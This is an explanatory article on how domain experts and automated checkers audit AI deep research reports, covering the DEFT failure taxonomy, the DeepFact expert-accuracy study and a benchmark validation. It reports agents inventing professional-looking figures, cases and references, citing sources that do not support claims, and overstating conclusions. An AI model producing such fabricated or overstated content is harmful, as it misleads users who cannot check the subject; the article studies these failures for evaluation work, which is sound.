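# Domain-expert audits of AI deep research reports in science, law and policy

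## What deep research reports are and what expert graders check

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans a series of web searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations, called a deep research report. The agent is built on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text and that here also operates a search engine and a browser. The reports read fluently whether or not they are accurate, and the person who asked the question often doesn't know the subject well enough to tell. In an expert audit, people with professional or research training in the subject check the report.

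Google released the first widely sold deep research product. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) announced it on 11 December 2024 for paying users of the Gemini assistant. Most other products followed early the next year. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced ChatGPT's version on 2 February, and *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) lists releases by Perplexity and xAI later that month.

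### From question to cited report

According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the agent first breaks the question into smaller tasks and shows this plan to the user, who can change it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the tools the agent then uses to three: a search that returns titles, web addresses and short snippets; a fetch that returns the content of a page; and a stop command. The agent alternates between search and fetch, basing each new query on what it has read so far, and collects evidence. After it stops, it writes the report from the question and that evidence.

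Some systems split this work among several models. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator assigns tasks, readers extract information from pages, an aggregator condenses the extracts for each task into a "mini-report", and a writer combines the mini-reports into the final text. Each extract carries an identifier, derived from its web address, that links it to its source. If the aggregator drops a qualification when it condenses a page, the writer cannot easily restore it, but the link to the page survives, so the sentence still looks sourced.

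Commercial products differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly follow the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and writing. OpenAI said its agent takes 5 to 30 minutes per report. The company also acknowledged at launch that the agent sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain a finding was.

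### Four ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is a false claim. A claim is any statement, usually one sentence, that a grader can check against evidence. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned a language model about their own papers. When asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem". In the paper, BVI stood for Blade Vortex Interaction, so the rest of the answer was wrong too.

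A claim can also be true while its citation fails to support it. For example, a report might correctly state that aspirin reduces blood clotting but link to a trial of another drug that says nothing about aspirin. Conversely, a source may support a false claim word for word.

An omission is evidence, authority or argument that a competent specialist would expect but the report lacks. One of the scientists asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The scientist noted that the answer was accurate but left out the main shakedown test, and that most of the lessons about improving the array had come from that kind of testing.

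The last fault is an overstated conclusion, one that is broader or more certain than its evidence allows. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial risk report by WebThinker, an open-source agent. The report claimed that a prediction model could identify risk pathways in advance, but it did not discuss how well such predictions hold up on new data or how a sudden policy change would affect them.

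### What a citation check leaves out

Many automated scores rely on citations because they are the easiest part of a report to check by machine. A typical procedure is FACT, which Zhang and colleagues adopted from an earlier benchmark. An automated judge (a language model that scores a report or checks its claims) extracts each statement paired with a web address, then decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, averaged over tasks.

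This calculation excludes sentences without a web address, so a report with ten well-supported cited sentences and ninety uncited ones would score 100%. It also misses omissions, because there is no sentence to extract. Some benchmarks cover uncited statements but still miss omissions. ReportBench, for example, checks uncited statements separately against the web, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

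Poor and outdated sources are harder to spot, because the citation itself may be accurate. In one case collected by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research repeatedly cited a third-party news aggregation site on how Apple's Face ID works, when Apple's own security paper was the obvious source. In another, OpenManus was asked to review recent research on gene transfer between species and relied mostly on papers from 2015 or earlier. In a third, Google's agent estimated the Chinese market for a part that carries current to metro trains, using a replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed rail. A checker would find that the rate matched the report, but the agent had also found and cited a 2023 paper about wear on an actual metro line and did not use it for the estimate.

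Azime and colleagues saw the same weakness in a small study. In early 2025 they had OpenAI's and Google's agents write surveys of language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, and three of the authors graded the results against published surveys. Both tools cited Facebook and Reddit, and they tended to draw on survey papers instead of the original research. Ordinary Google searches turned up more recent work. The study covered few reports, and the graders had written the questions themselves, so it illustrates the weakness but can't give an error rate.

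Citation checks can also reject a sound citation, because publishers often block automated readers and the judge then has no page to check the citation against. The agents have the same problem during their research. Unreadable web pages make up 11.2% of the defects in *EMBERS* (2026), a catalogue of defects in deep research systems.

### An error scheme built by scientists

If citations cover only part of the problem, graders need a longer list of things to check. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, built one from scientists' objections. Their system was a small retrieval tool, not a deep research agent. It ran Mixtral, an openly available model, and gave short answers drawn from a handful of papers.

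Two senior scientists wrote 68 questions about their own publications and commented on each answer. They and a model developer then labelled the comments, independently at first. Of the 49 resulting labels, 20 were common to both sides, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists, so developers and subject experts see partly different faults. After joint sessions, the team settled on 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (plausible but made-up content), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and technical failures.

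The scheme treats "incorrect" and "incomplete" as separate faults, so an answer can be either, both or neither. Someone can correct a wrong number by looking it up, but adding a missing method takes someone who knows that the method existed.

Ten more scientists from NASA Langley, all unpaid volunteers, then tried the scheme on answers about their own papers. In the first half of each session they criticised the answers freely, and in the second half they worked through a 34-question inventory. In the first half, all ten caught misinterpretations of their work and eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point, but only one set out to check the citations. With the inventory, at least five found invented citation details they had overlooked before. They also found the inventory tiring.

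This is a problem for anyone who treats expert reading as the gold standard, because these readers had written the papers in question. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software screen for fabricated references and wrong page numbers while experts look for missed points and faulty technical explanations. Ten volunteers from one institution are weak evidence for a general rule, but the split seems plausible because looking up a reference takes no knowledge of the field.

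### FINDER and DEFT: who coded the errors

The larger scheme does cover full agent reports. Zhang and colleagues work in the AI agent team of OPPO, a phone maker, and several of them helped build AFM, one of the systems tested. Their benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research tasks, which seven domain experts expanded from an earlier set, and 419 checklist items. They derived DEFT, a taxonomy of 14 failure types, from about 1,000 reports by 2025 versions of commercial and open-source agents. Generation (the writing stage) accounted for 38.76% of failures, retrieval for 33.10% and reasoning for 28.14%. The largest single type, at 18.95%, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent invents professional-looking figures, methods, cases or references.

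Language models did most of the coding. Five models from five different companies read the records of each run and proposed names for what had gone wrong, and further rounds of merging reduced these to 51 concepts. People on the team then grouped the concepts into the 14 types. Three experts independently labelled samples of 24 or 54 records and discussed their differences for about five hours after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to have assigned the final labels for the full set. Four experts compared its labels with their own on reports from two of the systems and found high agreement.

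The "nearly 20%" is a share of the failures that a model recorded, not of all claims or all reports. The category also rests partly on judgments of plausibility. In one example, an agent credited an investor's family fund with an audited annual return of 30.2% over twenty years. Zhang and colleagues call the figure likely fabricated because such data are generally not public, which is a reasonable inference but not proof.

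A model that codes for plausibility can make mistakes. The paper reprints a sample failure analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly labeled "Obsidian Bases", a core plugin of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) dates the plugin's introduction to 18 August 2025. The grading model had probably been trained on text older than the release and so mistook the new plugin for a fabrication. Analyses of this kind were used in the first stage of coding, so the error does not show that the final percentage is wrong, or by how much, but it is a reason to treat 18.95% as a rough figure.

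### Claims, rubrics and preferences

Graders' tasks differ between audits. In claim-by-claim checking, the grader compares one statement at a time with the evidence. This method catches false claims and bad citations and shows where they are in the report. It can also catch an overstated conclusion if the grader reads the evidence closely enough, but it is slow and can't catch omissions.

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that a grader uses to score the whole report. Rubrics can detect omissions if the people who wrote them thought of those omissions. One FINDER task, on why people accept misinformation, has a rubric item requiring the report to discuss how researchers measure the relevant psychological trait. A report that described the measurement incorrectly might still pass unless the grader also checked the facts.

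In pairwise preference grading, experts judge only which of two reports on the same question is better. They can do this quickly, and their judgment reflects qualities that no rubric lists, such as whether the report would be useful. They may notice an omission if the other report contains the missing material, but the comparison won't reveal it if both reports lack it. A preference also doesn't measure absolute quality, so the preferred report may still be bad.

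Some automated scores compare a report with a reference report. RACE, the quality score in FINDER, divides a report's marks by the sum of its own marks and the reference report's, so 50 means "as good as the reference". The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* reported that Google's agent "only scored 51 out of 100 points". That score means the judge, a Google model, rated the agent's reports about as good as the reference reports, which the same agent had written. It is easy to misread as a poor exam result.

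The results that Zhang and colleagues published show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Agent | RACE quality (50 = equal to reference) | Citation accuracy (%) | Checklist items passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 50.95 | 57.09 | 63.01 |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.25 | 65.98 | 57.52 |
| MiroFlow (English) | 42.20 | 22.73 | 72.19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.06 | 18.18 | 67.54 |

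A different system scored highest in each column. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest quality score of the systems tested but the second-highest checklist score.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Whatever the design, a verdict means little if a second expert would have reached another one. The plainest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders gave the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share:

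kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In an invented example, two graders label 100 claims as supported or unsupported. Both say "supported" for 70 claims and "unsupported" for 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. In the other 20, each grader says "supported" for ten claims that the other calls "unsupported". Each grader therefore uses "supported" 80 times, so by chance they would both choose it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both choose "unsupported" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each grader had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, which is why kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are of one kind.

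Zhang and colleagues used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human experts, it averaged 0.82 for one system and 0.85 for the other. These statistics measure only consistency, so two graders who share a misconception will still agree. To measure accuracy, researchers need to include test claims whose answers they already know, without telling graders which ones they are. In the DeepFact study, specialists judged 60.8% of such claims correctly.

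## Specialists checking claims in reports from their own fields

The 60.8% figure comes from an experiment in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) that tested the experts as well as the reports. The team, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, wanted a set of correctly labelled claims for measuring automated fact-checkers. Researchers usually build such a set by having experts label the claims once and treating their answers as the truth. The team first checked whether the experts were right often enough to use this method.

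Huang and colleagues released the paper in March 2026 and published a version with the same headline figures at a computational linguistics conference in July. Four of the six authors worked at Amazon, and the lead author was an intern there for part of the project. The team had a stake in the outcome because it went on to compare its own fact-checker with rival tools.

### Who checked which reports

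The graders were enrolled doctoral students. The team preferred them to senior researchers because faculty members in a pilot had broad knowledge but were often less attuned to detail. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in their field as first author. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each expert took three of the 15 reports in the test set, which implies five experts. They earned about $30 an hour on average, and full payment depended on passing a hidden quality check.

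Each expert wrote six research questions on topics they had published on or knew well. The questions had to require several sources and could not ask for predictions or opinions. Three agents from 2025 then wrote two reports each for each expert: OpenAI's agent running o3, Google's running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenDeepResearch, an openly available agent running the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen-32B. From each agent's pair, the expert chose the report they felt more confident checking.

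The team gave the experts these favourable conditions because of problems in the pilot. Doctoral-level annotators who worked on reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and less accurate when checking reports about retrieval (having a model look up documents before it answers), as were retrieval specialists checking reports about reinforcement learning, even though both topics belong to the same small area of computer science. Second annotators from a neighbouring topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. The team therefore relied on one well-matched expert per report, so the main results can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

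### The sample and the planted errors

Experts judged each sentence as a whole. They marked it supported if the literature backed every factual part and no equally credible source contradicted any part. They marked it contradictory if a reliable source refuted some part and no equally strong source backed that part, and inconclusive if the evidence was missing or unresolved. Experts had to search beyond the cited page, so they could also judge uncited sentences and catch claims that rested on outdated or disputed sources.

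A single report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences, and in the pilot a hard one could take hours to check, so the experts judged about 40 per report. To choose them, the team rated each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main conclusion fails without it) and set a quota for each level. In Huang and colleagues' example quotas, three quarters of the sample comes from the top two levels. Within each level, the team was more likely to sample claims that an automated checker, SmolAgents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had flagged as doubtful.

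This uses scarce expert time sensibly, but it finds more errors than a random sample would. Like any claim-by-claim check, it also misses what the report omits.

Among the sampled sentences the team hid its known-answer test claims, and it told the experts that there would be some. Most of the test claims were real sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error, of a kind that agents had made in the pilot. The errors fall into three classes, named after the stage of research at which they arise:

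- **Collection:** the evidence comes from the wrong place. One report credited Guo and colleagues with work on mobile DNA that spreads antibiotic resistance, and Forsberg and colleagues with a finding that resistance genes native to soil bacteria move less. The altered sentence swapped the two names.
- **Analysis:** the report misreads the evidence. "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300 cells.
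- **Generalization:** the conclusion outgrows the evidence. A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered sentence it became the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

The remaining test claims were sound. The team picked sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow factual point, had a language model check them against the source, and then reviewed them by hand.

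About a month after the main work, the experts saw all the test claims along with an explanation of how the team had made them. They agreed with 142 of the 143 answers (99.3%). They were no longer judging blind, but such high agreement makes it unlikely that a faulty answer key explains the low scores.

### What the 60.8% measures

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their labels. This score is hard to interpret because the team had built 120 of the claims to be false. Labeling every claim "unsupported" would have scored 83.9%, 23 points higher than the experts.

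Nobody would check a report that way, because it would mean rejecting every sound sentence. But the comparison shows that the 60.8% mostly measures how often experts notice a planted error. The totals also show that this rate was between 53% and 72.5%. If the experts accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, and if they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87. They therefore missed between 33 and 56 planted errors, which is a poor result for people who had chosen the questions, picked the reports and had money at stake.

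Experts may get far fewer than four in ten ordinary claims wrong. Suppose they accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the false ones. They would then be right about 87% of the time on a set in which 27% of claims were unsupported, the rate the team eventually found in its own sample. If they also rejected many sound claims, their accuracy would be much lower. Distinguishing these cases requires separate accuracy scores for sound and false claims.

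The planted errors may also be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. A sentence is still plausible after two authors' names are swapped, and someone who knows the science may never think to check who published what. In the NASA study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one scientist in ten set out to check citations without being asked. But each planted error had a definite answer that the expert could find, which isn't true of every dubious sentence in a real report.

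### Experts as judges of an argument

The team then changed the experts' job with a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An automated checker labels every claim. When its label differs from the current one, it submits a written argument with evidence. An auditor, here the original expert, decides whether that argument is stronger than the existing one. The team updates the labels before scoring the checker against them.

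Three such audits followed the unaided round. The first used SmolAgents with GPT-4.1, the second used the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, with the same model, and the third used DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and the team warned them that both the agents' labels and the experts' own labels contained mistakes. The experts' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

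Huang and colleagues broke down one audit by who was right before and after it. The shares add up to the first audit's score, and they convert neatly into whole claims:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Test claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
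| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

On 40 claims (28.0%), the expert was wrong and the agent was right, and the experts changed their minds on 32 of these (80%). On another 23 claims (16.1%), the expert was right and the agent was wrong, and the experts changed their minds on only four (17%). These changes corrected 32 answers and made four wrong, raising the number of correct answers from 87 to 115.

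The agent alone got 104 right, or 72.7%. If the experts had always deferred to the agent, they would have had the same score. They did better, so they must have judged at least some of the arguments on their merits.

The expert and the checker both got 16 claims wrong, and all 16 stayed wrong after the first audit. This was almost inevitable, because a checker that shares the expert's mistake doesn't dispute it, so the expert has no reason to reconsider. These shared mistakes made up more than half of the 28 errors that remained. Correcting any of them required a different checker that found evidence the first had missed. By the end of the third audit, 13 errors were left.

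In Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's Amazon members say auditing is easier because an auditor compares two finished cases, whereas an expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict alone. This explanation is plausible and fits the high rate of accepted corrections, but the experiment can't confirm it because other things also changed between rounds.

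### Familiarity, extra time and a drift towards "unsupported"

The experts saw the same reports and the same hidden test claims in every round, and they had more time to think. Huang and colleagues say the later rounds took less time because the experts had grown familiar with the claims and evidence. The three audits together took about half as many expert-hours as the unaided round. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its own labels for the same time without an agent, so it can't separate the effect of the agents' arguments from the effect of spending longer on the claims.

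The table shows that experts fixed none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent got wrong. This is weak evidence that a second look alone isn't enough. The procedure sends back only disputed claims, so the experts had little reason to look at those 16 again.

Better evidence comes from a side experiment in which agents audited one another. In every pairing, the combined verdicts scored higher than the audited agent had alone. The auditing agents didn't spend months becoming familiar with a report, so comparing two sets of evidence seems to help by itself. It is unknown how much of the experts' 30-point gain this explains.

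Another doubt comes from the lopsided mix of test claims, 120 planted errors and only 23 sound claims. A checker that objects to many claims will push experts towards "unsupported", which was the right answer 84% of the time. The final score of 90.9% means 130 correct answers, so the experts must have caught at least 107 of the planted errors, and even 107 would be a large improvement. But they could have reached the same score while rejecting as many as 13 of the sound claims. The audits clearly made experts better at catching errors, but we can't tell from the published totals whether they also made experts too suspicious.

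The sample is also small. The team resampled its 15 reports thousands of times, and the last audit's gain over the previous one persisted. That calculation treats the reports as independent, even though each expert supplied three. Five other doctoral students might have started well above or below 60.8%.

### What was wrong with the reports

Excluding planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims were ultimately labeled contradictory or inconclusive. In a public health report, one agent wrote that the PILLAR trial of 2024 had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injection of the HIV-prevention drug cabotegravir to a daily pill. The expert found that the cited press release covered other groups of patients and mentioned neither the trial nor the figure. The expert also objected that PILLAR was due to run until December 2025 and so couldn't have produced final results in 2024. The press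 release is the stronger objection, because an unfinished trial can still publish interim results. But it shows only that the citation doesn't support the claim, so "inconclusive" might have been a safer label than the expert's choice of "contradictory".

A report on language learning contained an error that checking its figures alone would not have caught. It cited a correlation of 0.798 between students' emotions and their engagement, but attributed it to positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment and added that anxiety reduced participation. The underlying study had treated emotions as a single measure, without separating positive from negative ones.

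The clearest overstated conclusion was in a report on construction scheduling, which called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for changing and uncertain conditions. The expert found recent surveys that praised the method but none that showed it was better than competing methods, and marked the claim inconclusive.

The 27.0% is not an error rate for deep research reports in general, because the sampling favoured claims that a checker had already flagged, and a long sentence failed if any detail in it failed. The figure also pools three 2025 agents that may have differed considerably. But it covers the claims that matter most to a report's conclusions, and the experts chose the reports they felt best able to check, so more than a quarter is a lot, even allowing for the sampling.

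### Automated checkers on the same claims

After settling the labels, the team scored several automated checkers on the 621 claims in the test set, counting both "contradictory" and "inconclusive" claims as "unsupported". In the table, recall is the share of supported claims that a checker accepted, and precision is the share of its accepted claims that were supported.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Cost per claim |
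|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 71.9 | 37.0 | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0 | 67.7 | 51.2 | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 76.3 | 40.6 | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5 | 69.2 | 58.3 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 66.7 | 98.9 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3 | 76.4 | 89.0 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 | not given |

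All the tools except the one in the last row used GPT-4.1. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that labelled every claim as supported would have scored slightly higher than any of the first four tools.

Those four tools split a sentence into small facts, search the web for each and look for a short snippet of text that confirms it. This works for a birth date, but a sentence in a research report often condenses evidence from a whole paper or several papers, and no snippet confirms it directly. When the tools find no confirmation, they tend to label the claim "unsupported", so they reject many good claims. The way the team combined the results makes this worse, because a sentence fails if any one of its facts fails. If a sentence contains six true facts and the tool confirms each with 90% reliability, it will confirm all six only about 53% of the time (assuming independent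 errors).

GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent that the team repurposed as a checker, made the opposite error. It accepted almost every supported claim, but the published rates imply that it also accepted roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent counting sources as support when they were merely on the same topic. Deeper searching raised the cost to 28 cents a claim and didn't improve accuracy.

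DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, plans several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then queries each document for specific details that the summary left out, such as which population a result applies to. If there still isn't enough evidence, it can search a second time before writing its verdict and argument. This catches many claims that are nearly right, but the published rates imply that the GPT-4.1 version failed to flag between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims.

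DeepFact-Eval accepted some claims that the human checker found to be wrong. One sentence described several question sets as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining facts from more than one place. The agent confirmed the names of the sets and accepted the sentence, but the human noticed that one of them, Natural Questions, generally isn't considered multi-hop. In another case, the agent found a paper stating that earlier researchers had proposed a specially trained scoring model, and took this as confirmation. The human checked the earlier work and found that those researchers had trained no such model.

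### Whether the labels favour the team's own checker

DeepFact-Eval's arguments influenced two of the three audits, so the 83.4% and 87.2% partly measure its agreement with labels it had helped to change. Under Audit-then-Score, a challenger's score can also rise during its own audit but never fall, even if every expert decision is correct. When an expert accepts its challenge, an answer that was scored as wrong is rescored as right, but an error it shares with the existing label isn't reviewed and still counts as right.

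There are still reasons to think the ranking is sound. The team reports that no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims, whose answers no agent could change. SmolAgents also helped shape the labels, in the first audit, but it scored only 68.8%, about the same as GPT-Researcher, which did not help shape them. DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 23.3 points. Some of that lead may come from DeepFact-Eval's own influence on the labels, and the GPT-5 version could benefit most because its arguments came last.

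SmolAgents, the checker that the audits started with, is also relevant to the drift towards "unsupported". Huang and colleagues list its precision as 58.0% and its recall as 86.7%. These figures are consistent with its accuracy only if they describe unsupported claims, whereas the other tools' figures describe supported ones. If so, SmolAgents rejected about 61% of all claims when only about 40% should have been rejected.

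The team also tested DeepFact-Eval on older collections of claims that others had labelled. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, its verdicts matched 84.6% of 188 labels. The team then re-examined the 29 disagreements and found 12 in which the abstract didn't establish the official label. Experts could settle ten of the others, and preferred the agent's explanation in four. Extrapolating from these results, the team raised its estimate of the agent's accuracy to 94.7%. This correction could again only raise the agent's score, because the team didn't re-examine the 159 claims on which the agent and the label agreed, some of which could be shared mistakes.

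ExpertQA is a collection of language model answers that experts labelled sentence by sentence. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, all of which the original experts had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect. New experts judged 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with the agent on 28. One disputed label had marked as correct a definition of an in-memory database as one that never saves data to disk, although many do. The new experts could use search engines and language models, which may have swayed them towards the agent's view, but that alone is unlikely to explain 28 out of 30. The result suggests that one-off expert labels are unreliable in other collections too.

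Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the labels to a checker's tendencies. They propose new expert audits once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, and they report every score against a numbered version of the label set, DeepFact-Bench. The July paper therefore describes the 83.4% as a result on a "frozen" release.

### Expert-hours and dollars per claim

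DeepFact-Bench contains 944 claims, of which 621 are in the test set and 323 come from five computer science reports that the team labelled in-house. The work took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At $30 an hour, that is nearly $13 per claim, about eleven times DeepFact-Eval's computing cost of $1.16 per claim.

On the test set, the first, unaided round took 65.5% of the expert-hours, and the three audits that followed took 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7%. The number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits. If the expert-hours for all 944 claims were split the same way, checking a claim unaided took roughly 17 minutes. Checking one took a little over half as long in the first audit and less than a third as long in the later audits.

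In a hypothetical report with 300 claims, 27% of them unsupported, an expert would need 85 hours to check every claim at 17 minutes each. An agent may have produced the report in half an hour. Running DeepFact-Eval on it would cost about $350. At its published error rates, the tool would flag around 90 claims, including about 26 that are supported, and miss about 18 that are not. An expert reviewing only the flagged claims at the pace of the first audit would need about 14 hours. This estimate is probably too low, because the experts in the audits knew the reports and had already checked the same claims once.

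## Researchers' judgments against an automated benchmark of literature reports

Checking every claim in a long report could take one person two working weeks at the pace of the DeepFact experts. Developers who want to compare many agents therefore use automated benchmarks, whose scores are supposed to match the judgments of researchers in the field. A validation study published in March 2026 tested whether they do, using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to computer science questions.

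Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AstaBench*, a larger set of tests for scientific agents. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes Asta Scholar QA, one of the tested systems. The validation team describes the benchmark's rubric method as its own, so the validation was not an outside audit. Other developers also rely on the benchmark. *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, reports results on it using the same automated judge.

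### How the benchmark scores a report

The 100 test questions came from users of OpenSciLM, a public tool that answers questions from scientific papers. Bragg and colleagues took about 8,000 queries in February 2025, used a language model to narrow them to 3,500 clear research requests in computer science, and drew 200 at random. Four of them picked the final 100 by hand.

The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four marks, and the overall score is their average:

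- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly.
- Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Coverage is the share of necessary points that the report makes, weighted by importance.

Many of the systems quote the papers they cite, and the judge relies on those quotations. A claim earns full marks for citation recall if its citations back all of it and include at least one supporting quotation. It earns half marks if the judge has only a paper's title and the title seems to fit. The judge never checks that the paper exists or that the quotation appears in it. Bragg and colleagues discarded quotations from systems that had no access to real literature, since those quotations would probably have been invented, but a misquotation by a system that does read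 papers would still pass.

The judge built a rubric of what a good answer to each question should cover. It read ten systems' answers, extracted the main points, merged duplicates and marked each point as critical or valuable, with critical points counting double. In head-to-head comparisons in the validation study, experts chose these rubrics 70% of the time, while they chose rubrics that a language model had written from its own knowledge 40% of the time and rubrics that people had written 28% of the time.

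But the rubric can't include a point that all ten systems missed, so the benchmark can't penalise omissions they share. The method also slightly favours systems whose answers were used to build the rubrics. Bragg and colleagues tested this on five systems by rebuilding the rubrics without each system's answers. The excluded system's coverage score fell by an average of 2.5 points for three of the five and by less than a point for the other two. A new agent whose answers weren't in the pool may have the same disadvantage.

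### Ranking whole systems

The validation study compared 2025 versions of six systems: Asta Scholar QA, a small open model trained on Asta Scholar QA's answers, OpenAI's and Perplexity's deep research agents, the commercial research assistant Elicit, and STORM, an academic system that writes Wikipedia-style articles.

Five experts, four of them in computer science, graded the reports. For each of 200 questions, two experts each read three reports and ranked them, with ties allowed. This gave 600 pairs of reports, each judged twice. The team assigned the questions at random, so the experts often judged topics outside their own research.

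| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Small model trained on its answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Six systems form 15 pairs. The experts' ranking and the benchmark's put 11 of these in the same order and four in opposite orders, so tau is (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47. Three of those four pairs include Elicit. Without it, the rankings differ on one of the remaining 10 pairs, and tau rises to 0.80.

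Bragg and colleagues had already reported these two values. The validation study's headline figures are slightly lower, at 0.40 and 0.70, perhaps because the team averaged two sets of questions or treated ties differently. On the pairs where both experts agreed, tau was 0.60 with Elicit and 1.00 without it.

Six systems are too few to give much confidence that the benchmark agrees with the experts. About 14% of random orderings would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the benchmark did. For the five systems other than Elicit, that share falls to about 4%, but the team removed Elicit after noticing the disagreement, which makes the closer match less convincing.

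The team removed Elicit because it suspects that reformatting spoiled the system's presentation. It had put all the reports into one format to keep the experts from favouring a system's style. The disagreement may also have arisen because Elicit's high benchmark score came mainly from its citation marks, and citations may have mattered less to the experts.

Agreement also depends on how different the systems are. Asta Scholar QA scored more than 20 points higher than Perplexity's agent on AstaBench, and the benchmark matched the experts' judgments 83.7% of the time when comparing reports by those two systems. It matched them 43.4% of the time when comparing Asta Scholar QA with the small model trained on its answers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same problem for automated judges of search engines, because good agreement across a mixed group of systems doesn't show that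 a judge can separate a strong system from a slightly stronger one.

### Ranking single reports

The match was much weaker on single reports. Tau was 0.25 across all pairs and 0.36 where both experts agreed. The benchmark's verdict (one report better, the other better, or a tie) matched an expert's on 51.6% of pairs. Because scores rarely tie exactly, the team counted close scores as ties, using a cut-off that made ties as common as in the experts' verdicts.

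The experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of pairs, so the benchmark's verdict matched an expert's almost as often as a second expert's did. But that is a low standard, and on the pairs where both experts agreed, the benchmark's verdict differed from theirs 37.6% of the time.

Many of the experts' disagreements with each other were between a tie and a narrow preference. The study reports 82.9% agreement if such cases get half credit, but this can't be right as described, because half credit for every disagreement would only raise agreement from 55.0% to 77.5%. Full credit for these cases would fit the figure better.

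A different judge model wouldn't have helped much. The team repeated the scoring with other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

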